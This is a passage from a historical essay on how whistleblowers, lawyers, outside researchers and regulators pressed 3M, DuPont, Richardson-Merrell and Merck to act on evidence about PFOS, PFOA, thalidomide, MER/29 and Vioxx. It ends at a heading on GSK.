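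3M then had to share that evidence outside the company, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires manufacturers to tell the EPA about any evidence that a product presents a substantial risk. In a May 1998 letter, 3M told the agency that it had measured PFOS in blood from around the United States, but it left out the animal experiments of the 1970s. In a second letter a year later, it reported 14 other fluorine chemicals that Hansen's team had found. 3M did not tell Hansen about either letter.

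Another employee went to the EPA directly. *Rich Purdy's resignation* (1999) is an email that Purdy, an environmental specialist at 3M, sent to company managers and two EPA officials, including Charles Auer. In it, he called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB" (a banned industrial chemical) and wrote that he found it unethical to put "markets, legal defensibility and image over environmental safety". 3M (1999) acknowledged in an April letter that Purdy had decided to stay, and he left in February 2000, according to Minnesota Public Radio (2005). He therefore used voice and the threat of exit together, and took his complaint outside the company while he still had access to the evidence.

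3M announced on 16 May 2000 that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals, including PFOA (3M, 2000). The affected products made up about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in sales.

Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, concluded that 3M withdrew PFOS mainly because it wanted to do the right thing. He thought the EPA posed almost no threat. To ban a chemical already on the market, the agency had to prove an unreasonable risk and weigh the substitutes. In 1991 a federal court had thrown out the agency's asbestos ban, which was backed by nearly ten years of work and a 45,000-page record. Auer agreed that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best".

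Higgins relied heavily on 3M's record of environmental responsibility and on his belief that it had approached the EPA before the law required it to. He wrote before the state of Minnesota released 3M's internal files, which make the company look much less forthcoming. In 2006, 3M paid $1.5 million to settle EPA charges that it had repeatedly failed to report promptly, though it admitted no wrongdoing. His conclusion about motive is no longer well supported, but his point about the EPA's weak legal powers is still sound, and it makes the agency's success harder to explain.

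Auer wrote that 3M decided to withdraw after "a series of discussions with EPA", and that the agency considered PFOS an unacceptable technology. He gave two main grounds for concern: widespread human exposure, which Hansen had documented, and a new study in which rats exposed to PFOS lost many of their young, including in the second generation. The EPA could not easily ban PFOS, but it could publicly describe it as persistent, accumulating and toxic. As Higgins notes, officials used almost the same words for PCBs and the pesticide DDT. 3M had reason to fear that description because it sold treatments for carpets and food packaging.

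Liability is the hardest motive to document, because a 3M spokesman told Higgins that the company was not really concerned about it. But a former lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out to him that a chemical that never breaks down can produce lawsuits for as long as scientists keep finding new effects. 3M's share price rose 5% after the announcement, which some observers attributed to investors expecting fewer claims. 3M later paid $850 million to settle with Minnesota and agreed to pay up to $12.5 billion to American water suppliers. The company could not have known those figures in 2000, but its lawyers had been worrying about PFOS in blood since the 1970s.

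EPA pressure probably best explains why 3M gave up the whole product line within three years of Hansen's first test, and Hansen's data gave the agency much of its case. Her data had more influence than she did personally, since Johnson might have given the work to another capable chemist, though perhaps not one who would have kept testing for so long against her managers' wishes. Neither she nor Johnson persuaded the executives directly. The reporting law mattered because it got their evidence to regulators, whom 3M could not reassign.

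3M's withdrawal left its customer DuPont and other companies "scrambling to find a new supplier", according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001). Instead of withdrawing too, DuPont began making PFOA itself.

### Robert Bilott and the C8 Science Panel

DuPont changed course because of a dispute over cattle. The Tennants, a farming family, owned land beside a DuPont landfill near the Washington Works, and their animals were dying after drinking from a creek. Local regulators told the family they were looking after the herd badly. The Tennants found Robert Bilott, a lawyer at a large firm who normally defended chemical companies, through a family connection. He took the case in the late 1990s and found a passing reference to PFOA in tens of thousands of pages of DuPont's files.

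According to Shapira and Zingales, Bilott's background helped because he knew how chemical companies kept their records and his firm paid him a salary through nearly twenty years of litigation, when most plaintiffs' lawyers would have had to settle early. He also refused to keep the documents to himself. DuPont asked a judge for a restraining order against him, and its lawyer cited the box-office success of *Erin Brockovich*, a film about a pollution lawsuit. The judge refused, Mother Jones reports. Bilott sent the evidence to the EPA, and reporters took it up.

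Some of Bilott's best evidence came from a DuPont lawyer who had trained employees to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. The lawyer had complained in emails that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right, without realising that its servers kept them. These complaints achieved little inside DuPont, but they helped Bilott defeat its attempts to dismiss a second lawsuit, brought on behalf of about 70,000 people with contaminated drinking water. That suit also depended on a 1999 ruling by West Virginia's highest court that people exposed to a hazardous substance could claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.

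In its 2004 settlement of the drinking-water case, DuPont agreed to support a study of PFOA's effects by independent scientists, known as the C8 Science Panel. The plaintiffs' lawyers used a $70 million award to offer each resident $400 for giving blood and answering questions about their health, although they could have kept a large share and divided the rest among the residents. Some 65,000 people took part. The panel could therefore look for disease in people who had drunk PFOA at the levels ordinary households had experienced, and the group was large enough to reveal effects that a few dozen factory workers could not. By the time it finished in 2012, the panel had linked PFOA to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. About 3,500 people with these conditions had claims against DuPont,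 which lost several test cases before settling the rest in 2017.

DuPont's toxicologists had known for decades that PFOA was dangerous, but they lacked evidence of this quality about the people living near the plant. A court settlement produced that evidence 13 years after a lawyer began reading the company's files and 21 years after DuPont refused to pay for further research.

The EPA played a smaller part. It accused DuPont of withholding what it knew about PFOA, and the resulting $16.5 million settlement in 2005 included the largest civil penalty the agency had then obtained under an environmental law. DuPont was reporting about $1 billion a year in revenue from products that depended on PFOA. Shapira and Zingales note that the bad publicity from the enforcement action mattered more than the money.

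DuPont stopped using PFOA in 2013, a year after the panel finished. This was 52 years after Hood's report on rats and 29 years after the meeting that rejected the incinerator. By the end of 2015, American manufacturers had eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products. DuPont's replacement, GenX, comes from the same chemical family, and its long-term health effects are still uncertain. 3M's announcement in 2000 came more than twenty years after Newmark identified PFOS in human blood. Outsiders were slow too, but most of their delay came before they knew there was anything to look for.

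### Why DuPont listened on CFCs

In 1988, the year it agreed to give up CFCs, DuPont learned that PFOA caused cancer in animals, and it kept using the chemical. A difference in leadership does not explain why the company treated the two differently. In 1984, Richard Heckert, who later approved the CFC phase-out as chairman, was vice-chairman, and Irving Shapiro, whose attitude to regulation had made the company more receptive on CFCs, was still a director. The surviving documents do not show that either man took part in the PFOA decision.

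Money accounts for part of the difference. DuPont could expect a ban on CFCs to create a market for its substitutes. But it earned a great deal from Teflon and had no replacement that would have made a ban on PFOA attractive. This explains why DuPont refused to stop using PFOA, but not why it refused to build a $1 million incinerator, which would have let it keep selling Teflon.

DuPont decided against the incinerator because nobody outside the company was asking for it. In 1984, the people drinking PFOA did not know it existed. By contrast, regulation of CFCs already looked likely when DuPont's scientists proposed a limit on their production in 1986. The EPA could order tests of an older chemical only if it had evidence of risk, and the companies held that evidence. DuPont had helped shape the law that set this rule. The cooperative approach that made its managers easier to persuade about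 CFCs had also helped protect PFOA from scrutiny.

DuPont's scientists won one argument about PFOA, over protecting workers. The company moved women away from the chemical and set strict exposure limits for its employees, but did nothing comparable for its neighbours. An illness among employees would have been much easier to trace to DuPont, because they worked there and doctors were already testing their blood.

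The two groups of scientists also had different outside connections. Mack McFarland linked DuPont to the government scientists who studied ozone. Hood and the medical staff could not have done the same for PFOA, because almost nobody outside DuPont and 3M was studying it.

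## Thalidomide and MER/29: a drug regulator with the power to refuse

Unlike the law on older chemicals such as PFOA, American drug law from 1938 required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine was safe before selling it. Between 1960 and 1962, the agency dealt with two drugs from Richardson-Merrell. It kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market before anyone at the agency knew the harm it could do. But it approved the cholesterol drug MER/29 based on falsified data, and the drug stayed on sale for two years.

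### An application that stayed incomplete

The FDA had 60 days to object to a drug application, and if it missed the deadline, the company could start selling the drug. But a reviewer could declare the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, had worked at the FDA for about a month when she received the thalidomide application in September 1960. In her *Autobiographical Reflections*, an oral history for the FDA, she recalls that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review. The drug was already selling well in Europe. West Germans were taking a million doses a day in 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey suspected that Merrell,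 the company division handling the drug, had put little effort into the application because it expected no trouble.

Three people reviewed the application, and each found gaps. The chemist, Lee Geismar, read German and caught mistakes in Merrell's translations of the original studies. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, pointed out that the drug might have seemed safe in animals because they absorbed very little of it. Kelsey reviewed the human trials. Merrell had sent reports from about thirty doctors, and many of the reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The historian Warsh (2018) stresses that Kelsey belonged to a team applying new professional standards, which the popular story of a lone heroine tends to leave out.

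Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed a painful tingling in their limbs after taking thalidomide for a long time. Some cases were severe and possibly irreversible. Joseph Murray, who dealt with the FDA for Merrell, had seen the letter at about the same time but had not mentioned it in several phone calls. In May, Kelsey wrote to Murray that the company had not been forthright about the nerve damage, an accusation he thought slightly libellous.

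The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. FDA staff had recently learned that newborns could not tolerate some drugs that adults could, and Kelsey had earlier worked on quinine and embryos. If a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, she reasoned, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell had tested the drug only in late pregnancy. It was unwilling to run a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label.

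Merrell had hoped to start selling thalidomide by Christmas 1960, the best season for sedatives, and a second Christmas was now approaching. Its representatives badgered Kelsey by phone and memo and complained to her superiors, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Murray was used to easier treatment. Warsh told Scientific American that Murray used to meet other FDA staff for long lunches and martinis. In September 1961 the company brought in doctors who had tested the drug, and they criticised the FDA until somebody asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, which nobody had the data to answer.

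On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia had noticed that mothers of babies with missing or shortened limbs had taken the drug. By the time most countries removed it, about 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Merrell formally withdrew its American application in March 1962.

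Kelsey admits that the news surprised her, and that her objections had been largely theoretical. Dick Williams, an FDA district chief who left to work for Richardson-Merrell in 1962, says in his own oral history for the FDA that she was "right for the wrong reasons" and very fortunate. Luck did play a part. By the autumn of 1961 Merrell was willing to print warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy, and it might have won approval within months if the news from Germany had come later. But the law required Merrell to show that the drug was safe, and it couldn't, so Kelsey did not have to predict the injury to refuse approval. Some people now want a regulator to have the same power over AI models.

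Kelsey's own leverage is harder to judge. If the FDA had approved the first application, Merrell would have been selling thalidomide for about a year when the Germans withdrew it. Geismar could have held up that application on the chemistry alone, so some delay was likely whoever reviewed the human trials. Several of Kelsey's colleagues also worried about drugs in pregnancy. Still, Kelsey had to find new deficiencies each time Merrell resubmitted, and one of the reviewers who used to lunch with Murray might have stopped looking after the second or third attempt.

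### Two and a half million tablets

Kelsey could stop Merrell from selling thalidomide, but not from giving it away. Companies could send unapproved drugs to qualified investigators as long as the label said the drug was experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs that companies neglect. Merrell sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of whom were pregnant, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Merrell ran this clinical trial as a sales campaign, telling many of the doctors that the drug was about to come on the market and that they need not bother much with records.

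The FDA did not know how widely Merrell had distributed the drug. When it asked the company in 1961 to question its investigators about nerve damage, the request covered only doctors who had used thalidomide for several months, and Merrell left out the other thousand or so. In December 1961 Merrell warned a limited group, including the thirty or forty doctors named in its application, but many others heard nothing until early 1962. The FDA asked for a complete list that April, after Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, returned from Germany and showed Kelsey photographs and case histories of affected children. Merrell did not report that it had finished recalling the tablets until 20 July.

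The FDA learned of seventeen affected births in the United States, and in about half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey doubted that the count was complete, because doctors had handed out tablets casually and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended in miscarriage or stillbirth. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, by the group US Thalidomide Survivors, puts the number of doses that entered the country at 5 million. Williams maintains that Merrell followed the rules on experimental drugs as they then stood. If he is right, the rules gave Kelsey authority over a drug's sale but almost none over its experimental use in people, which began much earlier.

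### MER/29 and Beulah Jordan

While Murray was pressing Kelsey to approve thalidomide, he was answering the FDA's questions about MER/29. The California Court of Appeal set out the evidence of what the company knew in *Toole v. Richardson-Merrell Inc*, a 1967 ruling in favour of a patient who developed cataracts in both eyes.

In March 1959 Merrell finished a test on monkeys and found abnormal changes in their blood. Van Maanen, the head of the biological laboratories, ordered a technician, Beulah Jordan, to falsify the chart. He had her record false body weights, continue the records of some monkeys past the dates of their deaths, and add a monkey that had never been in the test. Jordan protested to her supervisor, William King, who told her, "You do as he tells you and be quiet." Merrell sent the chart to the FDA in July with its application, which also contained invented blood test results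 for dead rats.

The FDA called the evidence for MER/29 incomplete, saw a low margin of safety and asked for longer studies in rats and dogs. Murray replied that the tests on rats and monkeys had shown no blood changes, which was untrue. Early in 1960, 25 of 36 rats in a long-term test developed clouded eyes and a dog went blind, but the company kept both results from the agency. The FDA approved the drug that April. Reviewers could see the gaps in Merrell's evidence for thalidomide, but the company had filled the gaps for MER/29 with invented data, which they could not easily detect from its paperwork.

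Outsiders soon found the hazard for themselves. In mid-1960 Loretta Fox, who had tested MER/29 on rats in Florida, told Merrell and the FDA that the animals' eyes had clouded. Merck, a rival drug company, told Merrell in January 1961 that its own rats and dogs had developed cataracts. The Mayo Clinic reported two patients with cataracts that October. In November, FDA officials said that MER/29 should come off the market. A Merrell vice-president vowed to defend it at every step, and the agency settled for a stern warning letter to doctors. Kelsey recalls that withdrawing a drug after approval was "quite a tedious procedure". The FDA was in a much weaker position once a product was on sale, and it faced the same problem decades later with the painkiller Vioxx.

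Jordan's account seems to have ended the deadlock. As the story is usually told, her husband shared a car pool with an FDA inspector and happened to mention what her superiors had made her do. In April 1962 FDA officials arrived unannounced at the company's laboratories and took all its records of animal experiments. Merrell's president then drafted a letter asking to withdraw the drug, and the agency suspended the drug's approval on 22 May. Time's *Medicine* reported that the company told 230,000 doctors it was acting "out of an abundance of caution".

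About 400,000 people had taken MER/29, and doctors had reported 490 cases of cataracts. The government prosecuted the company, and patients sued. One federal judge, Croake, had more than seventy MER/29 cases. In the California case the patient received $175,000 in compensation and, after the trial judge halved the jury's figure, $250,000 in punitive damages. Richardson-Merrell argued that junior staff were responsible for any wrongdoing. Van Maanen had ordered the falsification in 1959, and Jordan had failed to resist the order. The court ruled in 1967 that Van Maanen was senior enough to make the company liable.

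Jordan's protest inside the company had changed nothing, but the same information helped end sales within weeks once it reached people who could seize records. It added little to what the FDA knew about cataracts, but it gave inspectors reason to distrust the company's data and showed them where to look. Evidence from outside the company was mounting anyway, so Jordan probably brought the withdrawal forward by months rather than years. If her account had reached the FDA in the summer of 1959, while MER/29 was still awaiting approval, it might have kept all 400,000 patients from taking the drug.

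### What the law changed inside companies

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to tighten control of the drug industry and lower its prices. His bill was losing momentum when he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed a revised version in October, without most of the price measures. The new law ended automatic approval and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA also had to review the effectiveness of drugs it had already let through. The US Supreme Court later noted that more than 9,000 applications had taken effect since 1938 and that some 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market.

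The provisions on drug trials most directly addressed Merrell's conduct. Under the amendments and the FDA's 1963 rules, a company had to submit its animal results and trial plans before giving a new drug to anyone, name each investigator, and report alarming side effects immediately. Investigators had to keep proper records and obtain their patients' consent.

Companies now needed employees who could design a trial, document it and defend it to a sceptical reviewer. Kelsey saw trials improve as better-trained people began designing them, and she partly credited the legislation. Such employees could also argue that the FDA would reject poor work, an argument Jordan did not have. Even before the amendments, the threat of outside action had sometimes made Merrell's managers more candid. In March 1961 a vice-president urged his colleagues to tell the FDA promptly about 51 reports of thinning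 hair among MER/29 patients, because he wanted to protect the company from lawsuits.

Williams's job shows how Richardson-Merrell changed, though he attributes the change to the trouble over the two drugs rather than to the amendments. The president wanted a senior FDA official to monitor the company's divisions. Williams formally reported to the general counsel, but he could take a dispute with a division's manager straight to the president. Jordan had been able to complain only to a supervisor who sided with the man giving the orders. Williams recalls that his main aim was to bring out "every bit of laboratory data." He later set compliance standards for the company's factories worldwide. This is his account of his own success, and he had insisted on having nothing to do with the MER/29 case. But he also gives a commercial reason why the company might have supported him. Since it was trying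 to comply with the law, it wanted the FDA to make its competitors comply too, much as DuPont had wanted any limit on CFCs to bind European producers.

### The cost of delay

A regulator that can refuse a product without proof of harm will sometimes refuse or delay a good one. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm the 1962 amendments had done to patients. He concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs introduced each year without reducing the share that did not work, and had doubled the cost of developing a drug. He put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in a libertarian magazine.

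Peltzman also compared a typical disaster with a typical breakthrough. Two more years of testing might prevent another thalidomide, a benefit he valued at about $100 million, but might also delay another streptomycin, an antibiotic that treats tuberculosis, at a cost of about $1 billion. He thought the second event at least as likely as the first, as Reason (1973) reported. To break even on those figures, the extra testing would have to prevent ten disasters for every breakthrough it delayed.

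Officials have little reason to correct for this. Kelsey received a gold medal for holding back thalidomide, and Williams believed the medal "created a great incentive to do nothing". A reviewer who approves a harmful drug can expect newspapers and congressional committees to find its victims, but usually no one, not even their families, can identify the people who die because a useful drug is still under review.

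Defenders of the amendments have good grounds to doubt the size of Peltzman's estimate. He compared the number of new drugs after 1962 with the number he would have expected from earlier trends, so he attributed to the law the effects of anything else that slowed the industry. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had done nothing. Peltzman also inferred the value of new drugs largely from what people were willing to buy, which is a poor measure of benefit when the seller controls most of the evidence. MER/29 brought in $7 million in its first year, after the biggest promotional campaign in the company's history, while the *Medical Letter*, an independent publication for doctors, was warning that nobody had shown that lowering cholesterol helped patients.

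The direction of his finding is easier to accept. *Orphans in the Market* describes how the more rigorous trials were also expensive, and how the idea of "orphaned" drugs emerged as the new rules became established. But Peltzman estimated the cost of the requirements Congress added in 1962. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the 1938 law, which required evidence only of safety, so his figures provide little evidence about whether the FDA should have had the power she used.

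## Vioxx and Avandia: outside researchers and drugs already on sale

Frances Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because Merrell had to show it was safe. Once a drug is on sale, somebody else has to show it is dangerous, and the manufacturer usually holds most of the evidence. In the 2000s, outside doctors warned that two best-selling drugs might cause heart attacks. One was Vioxx, a painkiller from Merck, the company that had warned Merrell in 1961 about cataracts in animals given MER/29. The other was Avandia, a diabetes drug from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The doctors could see only part of the evidence on Vioxx, and it stayed on sale until one of Merck's own trials found a higher risk of heart attacks. They had far more to work with on Avandia, because a lawsuit over an unrelated drug had forced GSK to publish its trials.

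### What Merck's scientists suspected

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 contributes to pain and swelling, but COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs for years can develop bleeding ulcers. Vioxx (rofecoxib) blocks COX-2 but has little effect on COX-1. Merck hoped it would relieve arthritis without the bleeding, which the company's chief executive estimated killed 15,000 Americans a year.

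The two enzymes also affect blood clotting. COX-1 helps produce a substance that makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, stick together, while COX-2 helps produce one that keeps them apart. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) explained in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* that blocking only COX-2 could therefore make clots, and so heart attacks and strokes, more likely.

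Merck's scientists had worked out part of this before the drug went on sale. The evidence comes from company documents that two academics discussed at a Senate Finance Committee hearing in November 2004, published as *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, testified that in November 1996 Merck scientists expected patients on Vioxx to have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. At the time they attributed the difference to a protection that Vioxx lacked, not to harm it caused. By April 1998, according to Psaty, they knew that Vioxx also disabled one of the blood vessels' main defences against clumping platelets.

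Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford professor who had worked as a consultant for Merck, told the senators that emails from early 1997 showed Merck considering trials without people with weak hearts, so that heart problems would not show up. Merck also had to decide whether patients could take aspirin during a trial. Allowing it might erase Vioxx's advantage for the stomach, but one scientist wrote that patients might have more heart attacks without it, which would "kill the drug". In 1998 an internal analysis suggested that heart attacks were more common among people taking Vioxx than among people taking no drug. As far as Singh knew, Merck never published the analysis.

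Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, replied that in 1996 nobody had even theorized that drugs of this kind could damage the heart. That is a fair reply about 1996, but it does not address what Psaty and Singh said about 1998.

The academic Garret FitzGerald also had early findings that pointed to a risk. Merck followed them up without inviting him to help. When he suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the danger, both told him "Thank you and goodbye", according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing*.

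The FDA had its own warning from a reviewer, Maria Villalba, who noticed that heart attacks, strokes and similar events were more frequent on Vioxx than on placebo in six-week trials. She wrote that only a larger database could settle the question. Merck had tested the drug on about 5,000 patients, but fewer than 800 had taken the usual doses for a year or more. The agency approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a fast six-month review, because it hoped the drug would be safer for the stomach.

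### VIGOR and the article of 2001

Merck had already begun a larger trial, VIGOR, to test that hope. In it, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either naproxen or Vioxx at twice the usual dose. By March 2000 the company knew that Vioxx had halved the number of serious stomach problems and that heart attacks were about five times as common in the Vioxx group. Psaty calculated that if 1,000 such patients took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, they would have 24 fewer stomach problems, about eight of them serious, but six more heart attacks. The patients in VIGOR were at fairly low risk of heart attack, because Merck had excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts.

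The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000. In *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, Berman (2021) points out that the article reversed one comparison. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attack on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. This means that Vioxx patients had five times the risk of heart attack, but it sounds like good news about naproxen. The article also suggested that naproxen protected the heart, although an FDA reviewer noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this.

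The naproxen theory was still reasonable enough to take seriously. In laboratory tests, naproxen was about as good as low-dose aspirin at stopping platelets from clumping. VIGOR had no placebo group, so nobody could tell from it alone whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them. Merck checked two trials in which people with memory problems were taking Vioxx or a placebo, and Gilmartin testified that the company found no difference in heart problems between the two groups.

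Debabrata Mukherjee, Steven Nissen and Eric Topol, three cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, tried to answer the question from outside. They had no trial of their own, so they used the fuller VIGOR results that Merck had filed with the FDA. Among about 4,000 patients in each group, 45 on Vioxx and 20 on naproxen had a heart attack, a stroke or another serious clotting event. The risk was 2.38 times as high on Vioxx. This ratio is smaller than the one for heart attacks alone because it covers more kinds of event.

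VIGOR had no placebo group, so to find out which drug was responsible, Mukherjee and colleagues compared its Vioxx patients with 23,407 people who had taken a placebo in earlier trials of aspirin. About 0.52% of the placebo group had a heart attack each year, compared with 0.74% of the Vioxx patients. This suggested that Vioxx caused some of the harm. But rheumatoid arthritis itself raises the risk of a heart attack, and the cardiologists admitted that comparing patients from separate trials is always problematic. Two smaller trials of Vioxx had only 12 serious events between them. The cardiologists called for a proper trial and did not ask Merck to withdraw the drug.

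Singh was also asking for data. When Merck did not supply it, he added a slide to his lectures of a man hiding under a blanket, to represent the missing data. He testified that Merck warned him of serious consequences, and that a senior vice-president called several of Singh's superiors at Stanford to complain. The university then protested to Gilmartin, and the threats stopped at once. Singh could keep asking questions because his employer defended him, which a doctor in private practice could not have counted on.

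*Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) describes Merck's response to later outside studies as predictable. Each time, the company said that the study was flawed and that only randomised trials could settle the matter. Yet neither Merck nor the FDA began a trial designed for the purpose. Gilmartin disputed this, saying that Merck had arranged to count heart problems in three large placebo-controlled trials it was running for other reasons, and had agreed the plan with the FDA.

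### The label and the withdrawal

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, but Vioxx's label did not mention them until April 2002. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the senators that such a change normally takes several months at most. The agency had to negotiate the wording with Merck, which meanwhile was advertising the drug heavily. In 2001 Merck issued a press release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", and the FDA objected by letter. The new label put the heart attacks under "Precautions" instead of the more prominent "Warnings". It also advised against using the high dose for long periods. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, said doctors kept prescribing that dose as often as before.

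Merck's APPROVe trial, which ended sales of Vioxx, tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel from returning. It recruited 2,587 patients, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), and gave them either a placebo or the ordinary dose of Vioxx. An independent board of doctors and scientists monitored the results, which Merck's staff could not see. On 23 September 2004 the board told Merck that patients on Vioxx were having about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on the placebo. A week later, Merck withdrew the drug worldwide. Gilmartin thought the company could have kept selling it with a new label, but said that patients had other treatments.

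The members of that board had more leverage than any of Merck's critics. They were outsiders with a recognised role in a company trial, and they saw the results of a placebo comparison as they came in, so Merck could hardly object that they had used the wrong method or lacked the data. A similar board had noticed the excess of heart problems during VIGOR and asked experts to review the cases without knowing which drug each patient had taken.

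The Cleveland cardiologists probably changed much less. The FDA was already considering a new label when their article appeared, and APPROVe had been running since February 2000. But Gilmartin said the public debate after VIGOR made everyone more concerned, including Merck and the FDA, and encouraged further research. Three years of controversy may also have made it harder for Merck to keep Vioxx on sale with a stronger warning, though he did not say so.

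### What the unpublished trials contained

In 2009 Joseph Ross of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues studied how early the danger would have been visible if someone had kept a running total of the results from all of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of Vioxx. They pooled 30 trials with 20,152 patients, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. In the trials finished by December 2000, deaths and clotting events were about twice as common on Vioxx as on placebo, but there were too few to rule out chance. By June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug, the pooled increase was smaller, at 35%, but less likely to be due to chance.

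No outsider could have done this calculation in 2001. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that Merck had not published six of the trials, which included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled studies before APPROVe, and that these trials became public only through lawsuits. Merck said that Ross's team had used flawed methods and reached the wrong conclusions. Everyone on the team had consulted for people suing the company.

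Merck has always said it behaved properly. Gilmartin told the Senate Finance Committee that before APPROVe, trials with 28,000 patients had shown no extra risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. He pointed out that Merck had announced the VIGOR results in the month it received them, and that his own wife took Vioxx until the day of the withdrawal. Kweder agreed that Merck had acted responsibly. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in the letter *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of impropriety in the drug's development or marketing "simply false".

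Merck's early announcement of VIGOR counts in its favour, because without it the Cleveland cardiologists would have had nothing to re-examine. Gilmartin's claim that Merck had always published its trials is harder to accept, because Ross found six unpublished ones. The trials in people with memory problems also look less reassuring than Gilmartin suggested. Singh testified that in the data behind the 2002 label, almost twice as many patients died on Vioxx as on placebo. The label mentioned only that heart attacks were no more frequent. Ross's team counted deaths from any cause, which may partly explain why they saw a danger where Merck did not.

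### David Graham inside the FDA

After reading about VIGOR, Graham began his own study with Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan. His team searched the records of 1.39 million patients, of whom 26,748 had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The study took almost three years. Compared with patients on Celebrex, a rival COX-2 drug, those on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk.

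In August 2004 Graham prepared to tell a conference in France that doctors should stop prescribing high doses of Vioxx. In his written statement to the Senate, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) recalls that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting the paper. The director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change it because the FDA was not planning any such warning. On 22 September, the day before Merck's monitoring board made its decision, a manager in Graham's office called the study "a scientific rumor".

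Graham was an outsider to Merck, but within the FDA he was in much the same position as Kris Hansen at 3M. He had evidence that his superiors did not welcome and no authority to act on it. His Office of Drug Safety could only advise. The Office of New Drugs decided whether to restrict drugs that it had itself approved, so a warning from Graham implied that his colleagues had made a mistake. Kweder denied that the system was failing but did not object to an independent safety office.

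Graham also criticised the FDA's standard of proof. The agency normally requires about 95% statistical confidence before it accepts that a drug works, which protects patients from useless medicines. He said it demanded the same confidence before accepting that a drug on sale was harmful, which left patients exposed while the evidence built up. He compared this to leaving an umbrella at home unless the forecast gave at least a 95% chance of rain. The comparison is loose, because 90% statistical confidence does not mean a 90% chance of harm. But the standard mattered in Ross's figures for December 2000, when the rate of deaths and clots had doubled and the increase still fell short of the usual threshold.

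The acting head of the FDA called Graham a maverick on the eve of the hearing. FDA managers had also anonymously telephoned a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit him, according to a Washington Post story cited in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*. Gilmartin said Graham's study had played no part in Merck's decision. Graham may have influenced the debate about the FDA, but he does not seem to have shortened Vioxx's time on sale.

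His estimate of the harm became the best-known figure in the affair. He applied the increases in risk from VIGOR and APPROVe to the Americans who had used Vioxx over five years, and arrived at 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He thought that 30% to 40% of these people had died, or about 26,000 to 56,000. Using the lower risks in his own study, he got nearly 28,000 extra cases. Kweder objected that these figures came from a mathematical model, and that the same proportion of patients had died in both groups of VIGOR. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* accepts about 100,000 heart attacks but puts the deaths at only 10,000.

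*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* gives a much larger figure of 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. It multiplies the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe, a three-year trial, by 80 million users. This assumes that everyone who ever took Vioxx took it for as long as the trial's patients did, so the figure is almost certainly too high. The American toll was probably in the tens of thousands, but nobody can identify most of the victims, because heart attacks are also common in people who never took the drug.

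### The website GSK had to build

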